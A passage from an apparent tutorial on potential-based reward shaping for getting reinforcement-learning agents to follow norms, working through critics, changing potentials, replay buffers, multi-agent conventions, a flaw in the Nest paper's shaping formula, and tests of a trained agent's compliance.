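Clipping, which limits each reward to a fixed range, can permanently change the best policy. Clipping the robot's shaped rewards to between −1 and 1 turns the loss of 4.5 on entering the lawn into a loss of 1, and the reward of 15 on leaving into a reward of 1. The lawn route is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.10 and the path 0.73, so the robot complies, but another potential could just as easily make it break the norm. Adamczyk and colleagues avoided this by clipping the game's rewards before adding the shaping rewards.

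### A learned critic

PPO and similar methods train a critic, a network that estimates the value V(s) of each state. The agent becomes more likely to repeat an action when the outcome is better than the critic predicted. The difference on one step is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

With shaping, the correct values are V(s) − Φ(s). If the critic has learned them perfectly, the difference becomes

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

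Because the potentials cancel, shaping can affect the agent's choices only while the critic's estimates are imperfect, just as it affects Q-learning only until the agent has corrected its starting estimates. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the cancellation is exact only if terminal potentials are 0, the program handles time limits correctly and the reward is not normalised.

The critic also needs enough information to learn the potential. In the lava experiment, the potential depended on the agent's position on the whole map, but the critic received only the nearby cells as input. Two places that looked the same could have different potentials, and the critic had to give both the same value. A norm potential could cause the same problem if it depended on whether people were asleep behind a closed door. Giving the critic the potential as an extra input should make its estimates more accurate,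 but it would probably also shorten the time that shaping has any effect.

### Checklist

| Setting | What to do | Symptom if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True endings | Set the potential to 0 | The trained agent prefers an ending or a route that is worse under the base reward |
| Last step | Include the shaping reward −Φ(s) | The potential of the state before the end acts as a permanent reward or penalty |
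| Time limit that belongs to the task | Set the potential to 0, add no later value, and include the time remaining in the state | Value estimates are unstable, and the agent starts tasks it has no time to finish |
| Time limit used only for training | Keep the potential and add the estimated value of the last state | The agent seeks out or avoids places where earlier episodes were cut off |
| Violations that end the episode | Make the potentials before them positive, or add a large enough penalty | Fatal violations are frequent early in training, then become rarer |
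| Constant added to the potential | Match it to the starting estimates and the usual reward per step, then check the reward on the last step | The agent hardly improves, or it rushes towards or avoids every ending |
| Scale | Keep potentials below the reward for success | The agent's estimate for the final move falls when it first succeeds |
| Form of the extra reward | Subtract the old potential as well as adding the new one | The agent goes round in loops while its training reward rises |
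| Clipping and normalisation | Clip the task reward before adding shaping, and monitor the two separately | The agent's final behaviour changes when only the rescaling changes |
| Critic | Let it observe whatever the potential depends on | The critic's errors stay large in states that look alike but have different potentials |

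## Handling norms and potentials that change during training

Norms and potentials can change while an agent is learning. A council may open the lawn for the winter, or a designer may find a better way to score the robot's actions. The policy-invariance theorem originally assumed a fixed potential, but it also holds for a changing one if the program records which version applied at each step.

### Potentials that depend on time

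Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let the potential depend on the time at which the agent reaches a state. If the agent reaches s at time t and s′ at time t′, the shaping reward for the move between them is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The potential of each intermediate state counts twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, and the program must use the value from the time of arrival both times. The sum then telescopes as before, and shaping lowers the return by Φ(s₀, t₀), whatever the agent does. As usual, the potentials must stay bounded, and terminal states must have a potential of 0.

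This can go wrong even on the robot's two-step trip across the lawn. Suppose the start has a potential of 0, and the designer changes the lawn's potential while the robot is on the grass.

| Lawn's potential | Value subtracted on leaving | Shaping reward on entering | Shaping reward on leaving | Total at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5, then 0 | −5, from arrival | −4.5 | 5 | 0 |
| −5, then 0 | 0, the new value | −4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
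| 0, then −5 | 0, from arrival | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, then −5 | −5, the new value | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |

In the last row, the designer has just tightened the norm, and the robot earns 4.5 for breaking it. One such miscalculation does little harm, but a program that updates the potential after every step and always looks up the latest value can make it on every move. To avoid this, the program can save the potential's value when the robot arrives in a state and subtract that saved value on the next step.

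An agent can settle on a policy even if its potential never stops changing, which some researchers had believed was impossible. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a maze in which the program gave a cell a random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered it. In a second version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from it. Over 100 runs of each version, the agents still learned the shortest route of 41 steps, although they took longer than agents without shaping.

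They also proved that no set of starting estimates has the same effect as a changing potential, because starting estimates cannot include later changes. A designer can therefore use a new potential to influence exploration late in training.

The guarantee of policy invariance is simplest when the potential changes for reasons outside the agent, such as a date in the council's calendar. Bahrpeyma argues that if the potential depends on the agent's value estimates, the theorem applies to a larger process that includes the learner, and invariance in the original task does not follow automatically.

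### Replayed experience

Many algorithms, including DQN and soft actor-critic, save past steps in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of them. Each saved reward includes the potential as it was when the agent took the step, and the potential may have changed since then.

Keeping the original shaping rewards preserves the cancellation within each trip, but the agent learns from individual saved moves, not whole trips. Suppose the robot made all its saved crossings from the start position while the lawn's potential was −5, and has entered the lawn only from a side gate since the designer raised the potential to 0. If half the saved moves from the lawn to the goal come from each period, their rewards average 12.5. The robot then values stepping onto the lawn at −4.5 + 0.9 × 12.5 = 6.75 from the start position and 0.9 × 12.5 = 11.25 from the gate, although both moves are worth 9.00.

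Bahrpeyma compares several ways of handling saved steps:

| Treatment of saved steps | Do the shaping rewards cancel? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both original potentials | Yes, within each original trip | Samples mix old and new potentials |
| Recompute both with the current potential | Yes, as with a fixed potential | The correct estimates change with every update |
| Recompute only the potential on arrival | No | The guarantee no longer applies |
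| Change the potential rarely and empty the buffer each time | Yes, between changes | The agent loses experience |
| Limit how fast the potential changes | Only if the pairs match | Some error or instability remains |

Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which works best. For a norm that changes only occasionally, recomputing both potentials is probably best, because the agent keeps its experience and has an ordinary fixed potential between amendments. This requires saving the base reward separately from the shaping reward. PPO does not use a replay buffer, so it avoids this problem, but its critic still has to adjust to each new potential.

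### Turning any norm reward into a potential

A norm is often easier to write as a reward, such as "lose 2 points for stepping onto the lawn", than as a potential. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to convert any such reward into a potential that changes during training, while preserving policy invariance.

Call the norm reward N(s, a). While the agent learns its ordinary Q-values, it also learns a second set of values, Φ, from the negative of the norm reward. Once it has learned them, and if transitions are deterministic, they satisfy

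Φ(s, a) = −N(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

which rearranges to

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = N(s, a)

The left-hand side is the shaping reward from look-ahead advice, so the agent receives the norm reward as a difference of potentials. With random transitions, the two sides are equal on average.

Look-ahead advice requires the agent to add the potential back when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that the agent should add back the initial potential, Φ₀. If Φ starts at 0, the agent therefore adds nothing.

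One test used a 20-by-20 grid, with a norm reward for moving right or down, towards the goal. When this reward was added directly, the agent learned to go in loops and got worse with training. With the converted reward, it learned faster than an agent without the norm reward. The method also did best in a test of balancing a pole on a cart.

Five years later, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, of which Harutyunyan was a co-author, showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy. The error is in the amount to add back. From any time t onwards, the discounted shaping rewards are:

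- this step: γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ, aₜ)
- next step, times γ: γ²Φₜ₊₂(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) − γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)

and so on. Everything cancels except −Φₜ(sₜ, aₜ), so the agent has to add back the current potential, Φₜ. The earlier derivation started the sum at time 0, where the remainder is −Φ₀, and applied that result to every later decision.

In the robot example, N is −2 for stepping onto the lawn. The potential Φ for that action rises to 2, and the shaping reward becomes 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. The learned values are 7.29 for the path and 7.00 for the lawn, so the optimal policy has changed as it would under an ordinary penalty of 2. If the robot adds back the current potential of 2, the lawn's value returns to 9.00 and the robot crosses the lawn.

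No choice of Φ could have met both aims. If the shaping reward equals the norm reward, the agent maximises the base reward plus the norm reward, and the best policy for that sum may not be the best policy for the base reward alone. A designer who wants the norm to override the task can get the same result more simply with a penalty.

The original tests used helpful advice, so they did not reveal the problem. The 2020 paper used a 2-by-2 grid with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. Agents using the original method did not learn the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Agents that added back Φₜ learned it, but with helpful advice they learned more slowly than agents with no advice.

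The robot's first trip shows why. Suppose N is 2 for taking the path, all values start at 0, and both learning rates are 0.5. After the robot takes the path, Φ for that action falls to −1. The shaping reward for that step used the old potential of 0, so the Q-value is still 0. The robot now compares 0 − 1 = −1 for the path with 0 for the lawn and chooses the lawn, contrary to the advice. The shaping reward reflects the new potential only on later trips.

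### A bias that fades to zero

The same paper proposes a simpler method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns its Q-values from the base reward alone and learns Φ separately, as before. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. The minus sign is there because Φ comes from the negative of the norm reward. PIES resembles the permanent action bias, but it fades and takes future norm rewards into account.

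The advice never affects the Q-values directly, so the agent can recover from bad advice once the bias has faded. In the 2-by-2 grid, agents using PIES learned the optimal policy even with bad advice. With good advice, they learned faster than agents without advice in the larger grid and the pole-balancing task. However, the researchers tuned C, which sets how fast the bias fades, for each test. In the small grid, the best C was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, and a designer who does not know how good the advice is cannot choose C on this basis.

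When a norm's guidance fades out over training, compliance can end before training does. Suppose the base reward has no penalty for stepping onto the lawn, the norm reward for doing so is −3, and the robot knows the true value of each route. The lawn then scores 9.00 − 3ξ against 7.29 for the path, so the robot switches to the lawn when ξ falls below 0.57, 43% of the way through the fade. If the base reward includes a penalty of 2 for stepping onto the lawn, the path remains the better choice throughout, so PIES can reduce early violations and then safely fade out.

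### Correcting a bonus instead of fading it

Some agents need extra reward throughout training. Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), a method by Forbes and colleagues, keeps this reward but corrects it wherever it would change which action is best.

The agent estimates the base reward and the extra reward separately. Let V_E and V_I be the values of the current state for each, under the agent's current policy, let Q_E be an action's value under the base reward, and let F be the extra reward for that action. The method calculates

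Ω = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + F + γV_I(s′))

Ω is the total value of the state minus the total value of the action. If the action is worse than the current policy under the base reward, the method adds min(0, Ω − ε) to the shaping reward F, where ε is a tiny positive number, to keep a bad action from looking good. Otherwise it adds max(0, Ω), which keeps a good action from looking bad.

In the earlier robot example, the path has a bonus of 3 and the lawn has no penalty. If the robot currently crosses the lawn, Ω for the path is 9.00 − (7.29 + 3) = −1.29, so the method cuts the bonus to just under 1.71. If the robot currently takes the path, Ω for the lawn is (7.29 + 3) − 9.00 = 1.29. The method then gives the robot a reward of 1.29 for breaking the norm, which makes the two actions equal.

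When the robot is on the path, the two options therefore appear equally good, but when it is on the lawn, staying there appears slightly better. Forbes and colleagues call a policy like taking the path "unstable" and assume that a competent learning algorithm will not settle on it. Under that assumption, they prove that their method preserves the optimal policies. Unlike earlier methods, it allows the total extra reward to depend on the agent's actions.

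A designer can still use ADOPS for a norm by putting a large enough penalty in the base reward. With a penalty of 2 for the lawn, taking the path is already the better action, so ADOPS leaves the bonus of 3 unchanged.

Forbes and colleagues tested several methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, giving agents a bonus for seeing unfamiliar screens. One older method subtracts all the bonuses at the end of the episode. Undoing the discounting over as many as 4,500 steps could make this deduction around 10¹⁹, and the agents learned to stand still. Another method subtracts each bonus after a delay. Even with the best delay they found, a single step, this method did significantly worse than the uncorrected bonus.

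They also tried a version of PIES in which the bonus faded to zero halfway through training. Its agents did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the bonus ran out and never recovered. All three versions of ADOPS ended with much higher scores than PIES (p < 0.0001 for each). The best version introduced the correction gradually and also beat the uncorrected bonus, though less decisively (p = 0.038). These results come from one game and measure its score, so they support ADOPS as an aid to exploration but provide little evidence about norms.

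### Potentials from language and vision-language models

A designer can also use a model to supply the potential, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* does for simulated robot arms. The designer describes the goal in a sentence, and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, compares pairs of images from the robot's experience and picks the one closer to the goal. A smaller network learns a score from these choices. The potential is this score mapped to the range 0 to 0.9, just below the goal reward of 1, and is set to 0 in terminal states.

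The program collects new comparisons and retrains the network throughout training, so the potential keeps changing. The researchers used models with 8 and 16 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics card. They measured accuracy by checking the models' choices against the true distances in 10,000 comparisons per task. Always picking the same image would have scored 49.5%. As a baseline, they trained agents that received the learned score directly as extra reward.

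| Task | Correct choices | Learning with the potential | Learning with the score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster than no shaping | Faster than no shaping |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster | Held back |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster | Held back |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster | Held back |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster | Faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly faster | Worse than no shaping |
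| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly faster | Worse than no shaping |

The larger model picked the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed. In another test on the door task, the researchers replaced the model with a program that made errors at a fixed rate. Agents learned the task even when every choice was wrong, although they tended to start more slowly. Clear benefits began when 60% of the program's choices were correct.

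The program also recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer after each update. The researchers cite Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to justify this, but Bahrpeyma regards it as an open question whether the theorem does so, because the description does not specify whether the program recomputes both potentials. If it does, the potential stays fixed between updates, which differs from the case the theorem covers.

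Hounwanou and colleagues use a language model to break a task into subgoals, g, and to rate the agent's progress towards the current one between 0 and 1. Their shaping reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), where Φ is the rating and both terms use the same subgoal. The sum of these rewards does not telescope when the subgoal changes, so wrong ratings can change the optimal policies.

Suppose the robot finishes the subgoal "collect the parcel" with a score of 1, and its score for the next subgoal, "reach the door", is 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gains 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on arrival. On the next step it loses only 0.1, or 0.09 after discounting, so it keeps a real bonus of 0.81. If a mistaken plan included the subgoal "cross the lawn", the robot could earn a real bonus for the violation. To prevent this, the program should use the new subgoal in the first term: γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g). The numerical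 check had no subgoals, so it could not reveal the problem.

Their pilot study did not test the potential either, because they switched shaping off. The language model would have needed about two calls per step, which would have taken weeks on their hardware. Saving each score for use on the next step would remove about half of those calls. It would also keep a state's score the same across both steps, even if the model would score that state differently on a second call.

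If shaping is implemented correctly, the theorem guarantees that a model's mistakes in the potential won't change the optimal policies, but they can still affect behaviour during training. The theorem also doesn't correct errors in the base reward. If a designer uses the same model to detect violations and apply penalties, a model that mistakes the lawn for a path will omit the penalty, and shaping will preserve the wrong optimum. Neither study tested a model on judging compliance with a norm, so their accuracy figures may not apply to that task.

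### When a norm is amended

Suppose the council bans crossing the lawn after the robot has already learned to cross it. The robot's estimates are 7.29 for taking the path, 9.00 for stepping onto the lawn and 10.00 for leaving it. If the designer's only change is to give the lawn a potential of −5, the next crossing, with a learning rate of 0.5, lowers the estimate for stepping onto the lawn to 6.75. The robot then switches to the path. After two more crossings through random exploration, that estimate rises to 7.31, just above the path's 7.29, and the robot goes back to crossing the lawn. If the robot makes one exploratory crossing in every twenty starts, the new potential produces mostly compliant behaviour for about forty starts.

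A penalty of 2 makes the change permanent. With the penalty alone, the robot's estimate for the lawn falls below its estimate for the path after three crossings. With the potential as well, this happens after one crossing, and later crossings do not bring the robot back to the lawn.

If the designer wants to replace a potential without disturbing what the robot has learned, each estimate can be converted to the new potential:

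new estimate = old estimate + old potential − new potential

For leaving the lawn, this gives 10 + 0 − (−5) = 15, so the next crossing leaves every estimate unchanged. The conversion therefore also removes the temporary guidance. It is suitable for correcting the scores but not for changing the robot's behaviour.

| How the norm affects the agent | What to do after an amendment |
|---|---|
| Potential | Replace it and recompute saved shaping rewards |
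| Penalty | Recompute saved base rewards and retrain, as with a restraining bolt |
| Potential from a formula | Build a new automaton and safe set, and retrain if the agent's inputs change |
| Potential from a vision-language model | Change the prompt, collect new comparisons and retrain the scoring network |
| Fading bias | Learn the new advice and restart the fade, keeping the Q-values if the base reward is unchanged |
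| Permanent action bias | Change the score, with no retraining if the values do not depend on it |

Recomputing saved rewards works only if the saved states contain everything the new rule mentions. If the council bans crossing only during picnics, and the robot never recorded whether anyone was having one, the designer cannot tell which old crossings break the new rule. Discarding those steps is safer than letting the robot keep learning from the old rule.

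Lifting a ban is less urgent, because a robot that stays on the path does nothing wrong. But if the designer has switched exploration off, the robot needs further training to learn that the lawn is now worth 9.00.

Designers can prepare for expected changes to a norm by including its status in the robot's state. For example, a robot that observes whether a lawn is open can learn both cases in advance and switch between them when the lawn opens or closes. The potential function can then stay fixed, because it depends on the lawn's observed status rather than on the time of training.

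## Applying potentials when several agents learn

The examples so far had a single robot, and nothing else in its environment learned. When several agents learn together, the best action for each can depend on what the others do. Potentials still leave the stable outcomes unchanged, but they can have a lasting effect on which one the agents reach.

### Norms as conventions

Many norms are conventions, which people follow because other people follow them. Driving on the right works as well as driving on the left, as long as everyone on the road does the same. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each has to keep left or keep right. If they make the same choice, they pass and earn 1 point each; otherwise they block each other and earn nothing.

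| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | 1 each | 0 each |
| First driver keeps right | 0 each | 1 each |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy. "Both keep left" is an equilibrium because a driver who switches alone goes from 1 point to 0. "Both keep right" is another. In a third, both drivers choose a side by tossing a coin and earn 0.5 points on average. A norm such as "keep right" selects one of these equilibria.

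### What shaping preserves

In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that potentials on states leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. When the policies of all the other agents are fixed, an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which shaping lowers the return of each of its policies by the same amount, Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore doesn't change which of its policies are best responses to the others. The argument applies to each agent separately, so agents can have different potentials, and some can have none.

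In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved the same result by another method. They also added a converse, which is that if the extra reward is not a difference of potentials, there may be a game in which it changes the equilibria.

The theorem does not establish which equilibrium the agents will reach. The convergence guarantee for a single agent with a Q-table does not hold when other agents are also learning, because each agent's environment keeps changing. A potential affects which actions the agents try early on, and this can determine the policies they end up with.

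### Choosing a side of the road

Suppose both drivers use Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and all their estimates start at 0. At the first meeting, each picks a side at random. If they pick the same side, their estimates for it rise to 0.5 and they usually keep choosing it. If they pick different sides, the estimates stay at 0 and they choose at random again. About half of all pairs settle on the left and half on the right.

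A designer who wants both drivers to keep right can use look-ahead advice to put a potential of 1 on that action, which is the same as starting its estimate at 1. Both drivers then keep right at their first meeting and earn 1 point, so the estimate stays at 1. If one driver later explores by moving left, the other's estimate for keeping right falls to 0.5, which is still above its estimate of 0 for moving left. A potential on states couldn't create this preference, because it would raise both estimates equally.

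Devlin and Kudenko proved their theorem only for potentials on states, but they expected it to extend to potentials on actions. The same reasoning supports this, because each driver faces a single-agent problem when the other drivers' policies are fixed, and look-ahead advice preserves the optimal policies of such a problem.

More training undid the compliance of the robot on the lawn, but it does not undo the drivers' compliance, because a driver gains nothing by switching sides alone. For the same reason, more training does not correct a designer's mistake. A wrong potential only delays a single agent that keeps learning, but it can leave a group permanently following the wrong convention. If the law requires driving on the left and the designer puts the potential on the right, the drivers learn to keep right and have no reason to change.

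Designers also have to coordinate their choice of potentials. If one driver has a potential of 1 on the right and the other has a potential of 1 on the left, they block each other until one of them explores, which takes about ten meetings on average. If only one driver has a potential, the other soon follows, since it earns points only by choosing the same side. A robot that joins traffic where everybody already keeps left has one best reply, so a potential can only help it learn that reply sooner.

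Game theorists also use "potential" in another sense, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that people regularly confuse the two. A potential game has a single function of everyone's choices that rises by exactly as much as any agent gains by switching alone. The driver game is a potential game because both drivers always earn the same. If agents in such a game take turns switching, and switch only when they gain by it, they always reach an equilibrium, but their starting point affects which one.

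### Experiments on coordination

Devlin and Kudenko tested their theorem on a small game with two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe option worth 9 points and a risky one. If it takes the risk, each agent picks one of two actions, and both earn 10 points if their actions match or lose 10 if they do not. The three equilibria are playing safe and matching on either of the two actions.

The researchers trained pairs of Q-learning agents for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times.

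| Extra reward | Agents reach the 10-point outcome | Otherwise they learn to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% of the time | Play safe |
| Potential that favours matching | 100% | – |
| Potential that favours mismatching | 0% | Play safe |
| Fixed rewards that favour mismatching | 0% | Mismatch |

With the misleading potential, the agents settled on playing safe after 10,000 episodes, whereas agents without shaping took 29,000 to become stable. The agents with the potential did not learn to mismatch, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. The fixed rewards made mismatching an equilibrium by giving 10 points for taking the risk and another 30 for mismatching. A mismatch was then worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 10 + 10 = 20 for a match.

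In *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) used potentials in a harder task, simulated robot football. A team of "takers" had to win the ball from a larger team of "keepers". One potential encouraged the takers to spread out. Another, defined on state-action pairs, encouraged one taker to tackle while the others marked opponents. This division of roles resembles a convention, because which taker tackles matters less than having exactly one do so.

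The shaped teams became stable sooner than the unshaped ones. With three takers against four keepers on a large pitch, they also won the ball faster at the end of training. The researchers caution that a misleading potential could have made the final result worse.

### When each agent gains by violating the norm

A potential cannot help in this way if compliance is not an equilibrium. Suppose two delivery robots use the same park, and each time one crosses the lawn, it leaves mud on the path that makes the other lose 3 points. The table gives the return for one robot.

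| | Other robot takes the path | Other robot crosses the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Take the path | 7.29 | 4.29 |
| Cross the lawn | 9.00 | 6.00 |

Each robot earns 1.71 more by crossing than by keeping to the path, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to cross and earn 6.00 each, although they would earn 7.29 each if both kept to the path. This is a social dilemma with the same form as the prisoner's dilemma. As with a single robot, adding a potential doesn't change the gain from crossing, so both still cross at equilibrium.

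To make compliance an equilibrium, the designer has to change the game, for example with a penalty of more than 1.71 for each crossing. The designer could instead give each robot the sum of both returns. If both take the path, the sum is 14.58. It falls to 13.29 if one crosses and 12.00 if both do, so each robot does best by taking the path. Garrido-Merchán accepts that summing rewards may be the right engineering decision, but argues that designers must report it as a change to the problem, not as a way to solve it faster.

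Garrido-Merchán also gives an example with road traffic. One road always costs a driver 1, and the cost of the other equals the share of traffic on it. Drivers who consider only their own costs all take the second road, so each has a cost of 1. A toll equal to the congestion they cause makes half of them switch, and the average cost, excluding the toll, falls to 0.75.

Someone also has to detect violations before they can be penalised. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied this problem in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* with competing language model agents, such as marketing agents that may post misleading content to win attention. In three simulated environments, enforcement resisted exploitation when it tracked each agent's reliability and raised the penalty for repeated misbehaviour.

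Compliance can become an equilibrium without a penalty if the same robots meet every day. Suppose each robot takes the path until the other crosses the lawn, and then crosses every day. The robot that crosses first gains 1.71 that day but loses 7.29 − 6.00 = 1.29 on every later day. If the daily discount factor is at least 1.71 / (1.71 + 1.29) = 0.57, the discounted later losses add up to at least as much as the gain. Each robot has to remember whether the other has crossed. A single exploratory crossing would also set off permanent retaliation, so in practice the robots would need a more forgiving policy.

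Crossing every day is also still an equilibrium, so a potential could help the robots reach the compliant equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko cite a study by Babes and colleagues of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent with a potential led an agent without one to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

### Nest: warnings in a simulated pandemic

*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) applies shaping to social norms in a larger group. Its framework, Nest, has three kinds of social reaction. A "sanction" is a punishment, here forced quarantine. A "tell" is an explicit warning that a behaviour may be punished, and a "hint" is an indirect sign of disapproval, such as coldness towards someone who is sniffling. Agents treat tells and hints as advice about possible sanctions, and this advice enters their learning as a shaping reward.

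The researchers simulated a pandemic among 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. The agents moved between home, a park, a café and a clinic, and a norm prohibited agents with visible symptoms from being in the three public places. The agents trained with Q-learning for 100,000 steps, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

The study compared five kinds of society. Primitive agents did not react to one another, and Penalty agents used only sanctions. Agents in the other three societies replaced about half of those sanctions with softer reactions: expressed emotions in Emote, tells in Tell, and hints in Nest.

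| Society | Healthy | Died | Vaccinated | Infected agents who stayed at home | Goal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | 46.3% | 41.0% | 82.4% | 61% | 0.19 |
| Penalty | 77.6% | 19.8% | 36.7% | 96% | 0.26 |
| Emote | 67.1% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 95% | 0.23 |
| Tell | 76.3% | 20.8% | 35.3% | 95% | 0.26 |
| Nest | 97.5% | 2.1% | 93.6% | 99% | 0.31 |

Nest did best on every measure, but this is weak evidence that shaping improved compliance. At least 95% of infected agents stayed at home in all four societies with sanctions, so there was little room for improvement. Nest differed most from the other three in vaccination, which the norm did not require and which may explain much of the difference in deaths. The Tell society also used shaping, with more weight on each warning than in Nest, but its results were close to those of Penalty, which used none. Emote is the closest comparison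 because, according to the researchers, it is Nest without the shaping reward.

Later work by the same group has moved towards values and explanations. In Exanna, a framework by Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), agents consider their own and others' values when they give reasons for departing from a norm. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, by Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), sets out a research agenda for keeping norms in line with people's values. "Equilibrium" here means this agreement, not a Nash equilibrium.

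### The formula printed for Nest

Tzeng and colleagues describe a tell or hint as look-ahead advice, and print the shaping reward as

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γκΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here κ is the probability that the reward or punishment in the warning will follow. They set κ to 0.3 for hints and 0.5 for tells, with γ = 0.9. If κ were 1, this would be ordinary look-ahead advice. For any smaller κ, the sum no longer telescopes. Writing Φₜ for the potential of the state and action at step t, the discounted shaping rewards are:

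- first step: γκΦ₁ − Φ₀
- second step, times γ: γ²κΦ₂ − γΦ₁
- third step, times γ²: γ³κΦ₃ − γ²Φ₂

The first line adds only κγΦ₁, but the second subtracts all of γΦ₁, leaving −(1 − κ)γΦ₁. Likewise, −(1 − κ)γᵗΦₜ remains at every later step t. Adding the potential back when the agent chooses an action corrects for −Φ₀ but not for these later terms.

A warning of punishment gives an action a negative potential, so the remaining terms are positive and the agent earns a net reward for the action the warning was meant to prevent. Suppose a hint gives visiting the café while ill a potential of −1, and all other potentials are 0. An agent that makes the visit on its second step loses 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 on the first step and gains 1 on the second, which is worth 0.9 after discounting, for a net gain of 0.63.

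This is a problem with the formula as printed, and the program may have computed something else. Elsewhere in the paper, Tzeng and colleagues describe κ as a weight, so that a hint counts for 30% of an actual sanction. If the program added 30% of the sanction to the agent's reward, hints were small ordinary penalties, which would fit the high compliance in Nest better than the printed formula does. Tzeng's dissertation, *Understanding the Interplay of Social Signals and Values in Norm Emergence*, has the same formula and calls κ the "certainty" of the reward, which doesn't show what the program computed. The researchers have published their code, so it should be possible to check how the program used κ.

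The formula is easy to repair by multiplying both potentials by κ:

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γκΦ(s′, a′) − κΦ(s, a)

This is look-ahead advice with the potential κΦ, so the shaping rewards telescope, and the agent adds κΦ back when it chooses an action. A less certain warning gives weaker guidance without leaving a residual reward. If κ changes during training, the program has to save the value of κ at each step, as with any changing potential.

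Using κ in only one term is equivalent to shaping with the wrong discount factor, which for hints is 0.27 instead of 0.9. *SAT-MARL* (2020) describes a smaller mismatch of this kind, with a factor of 1 in the shaping reward and 0.95 in the learning algorithm. It acknowledges that this loses the theoretical guarantee but reports a negligible effect in practice. That result does not carry over to Nest, because the mismatch in *SAT-MARL* leaves 0.05 of each later potential, measured from the step before, while the mismatch in Nest leaves 0.63 with the opposite sign.

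### Recent work on potentials and conventions

Researchers continue to use exact potentials with several agents, mostly to improve teamwork or speed up learning. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes its own proof that potentials preserve Nash equilibria. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses a potential that changes over time to give cooperating agents credit for their contributions. *ARMS* (2026) learns a shaping reward for tasks where rewards are rare, and is also meant to preserve Nash equilibria.

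Work on conventions tends to use other methods. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains agents to work with unfamiliar partners in games where they have to choose the same action, meet at the same landmark or use tools in the same order. In one version of each game, all the conventions are equally valuable, as in the driver game.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) studies a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. Agents given extra rewards for predictability, shared values and awareness of who has the advantage did better than agents given only the task reward. Because these rewards were added to the task reward, they may have changed the game's equilibria instead of helping the agents reach a good one.

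There seems to be little or no direct evidence on using an exact potential to establish a social convention. Games like those in *ConventionPlay* would be good for testing this, because when all conventions give the same reward, a potential could change which one the agents adopt without having to outweigh a difference in reward.

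## Testing whether the trained agent complies

A robot that keeps to the path may have learned that the path is better. Or it may not yet have learned the value of the shortcut, or a bug may be penalising it for crossing the lawn. These cases look the same in a short trial, so a designer needs several tests to tell them apart.

Unless stated otherwise, the robot in these tests receives a penalty of 2 for stepping onto the lawn, and the potential is −5 on the lawn and 0 everywhere else.

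### Solve a small version exactly

The designer can solve a small model by value iteration. This starts every state at a value of 0, then repeatedly updates each value to the highest sum of reward and discounted next-state value available from any action, until the values stop changing. For the robot, this happens after four rounds. The designer should run value iteration once with the base reward and once with the shaped reward, using the same reward code as the training program.

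*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) restates the equation that the two solutions should satisfy, Q′∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s). At the start, both solutions should give 7.29 for the path and 7.00 for the lawn. The value of leaving the lawn should rise from 10 to 15. With look-ahead advice, the designer adds Φ(s, a) to the shaped values before comparing them.

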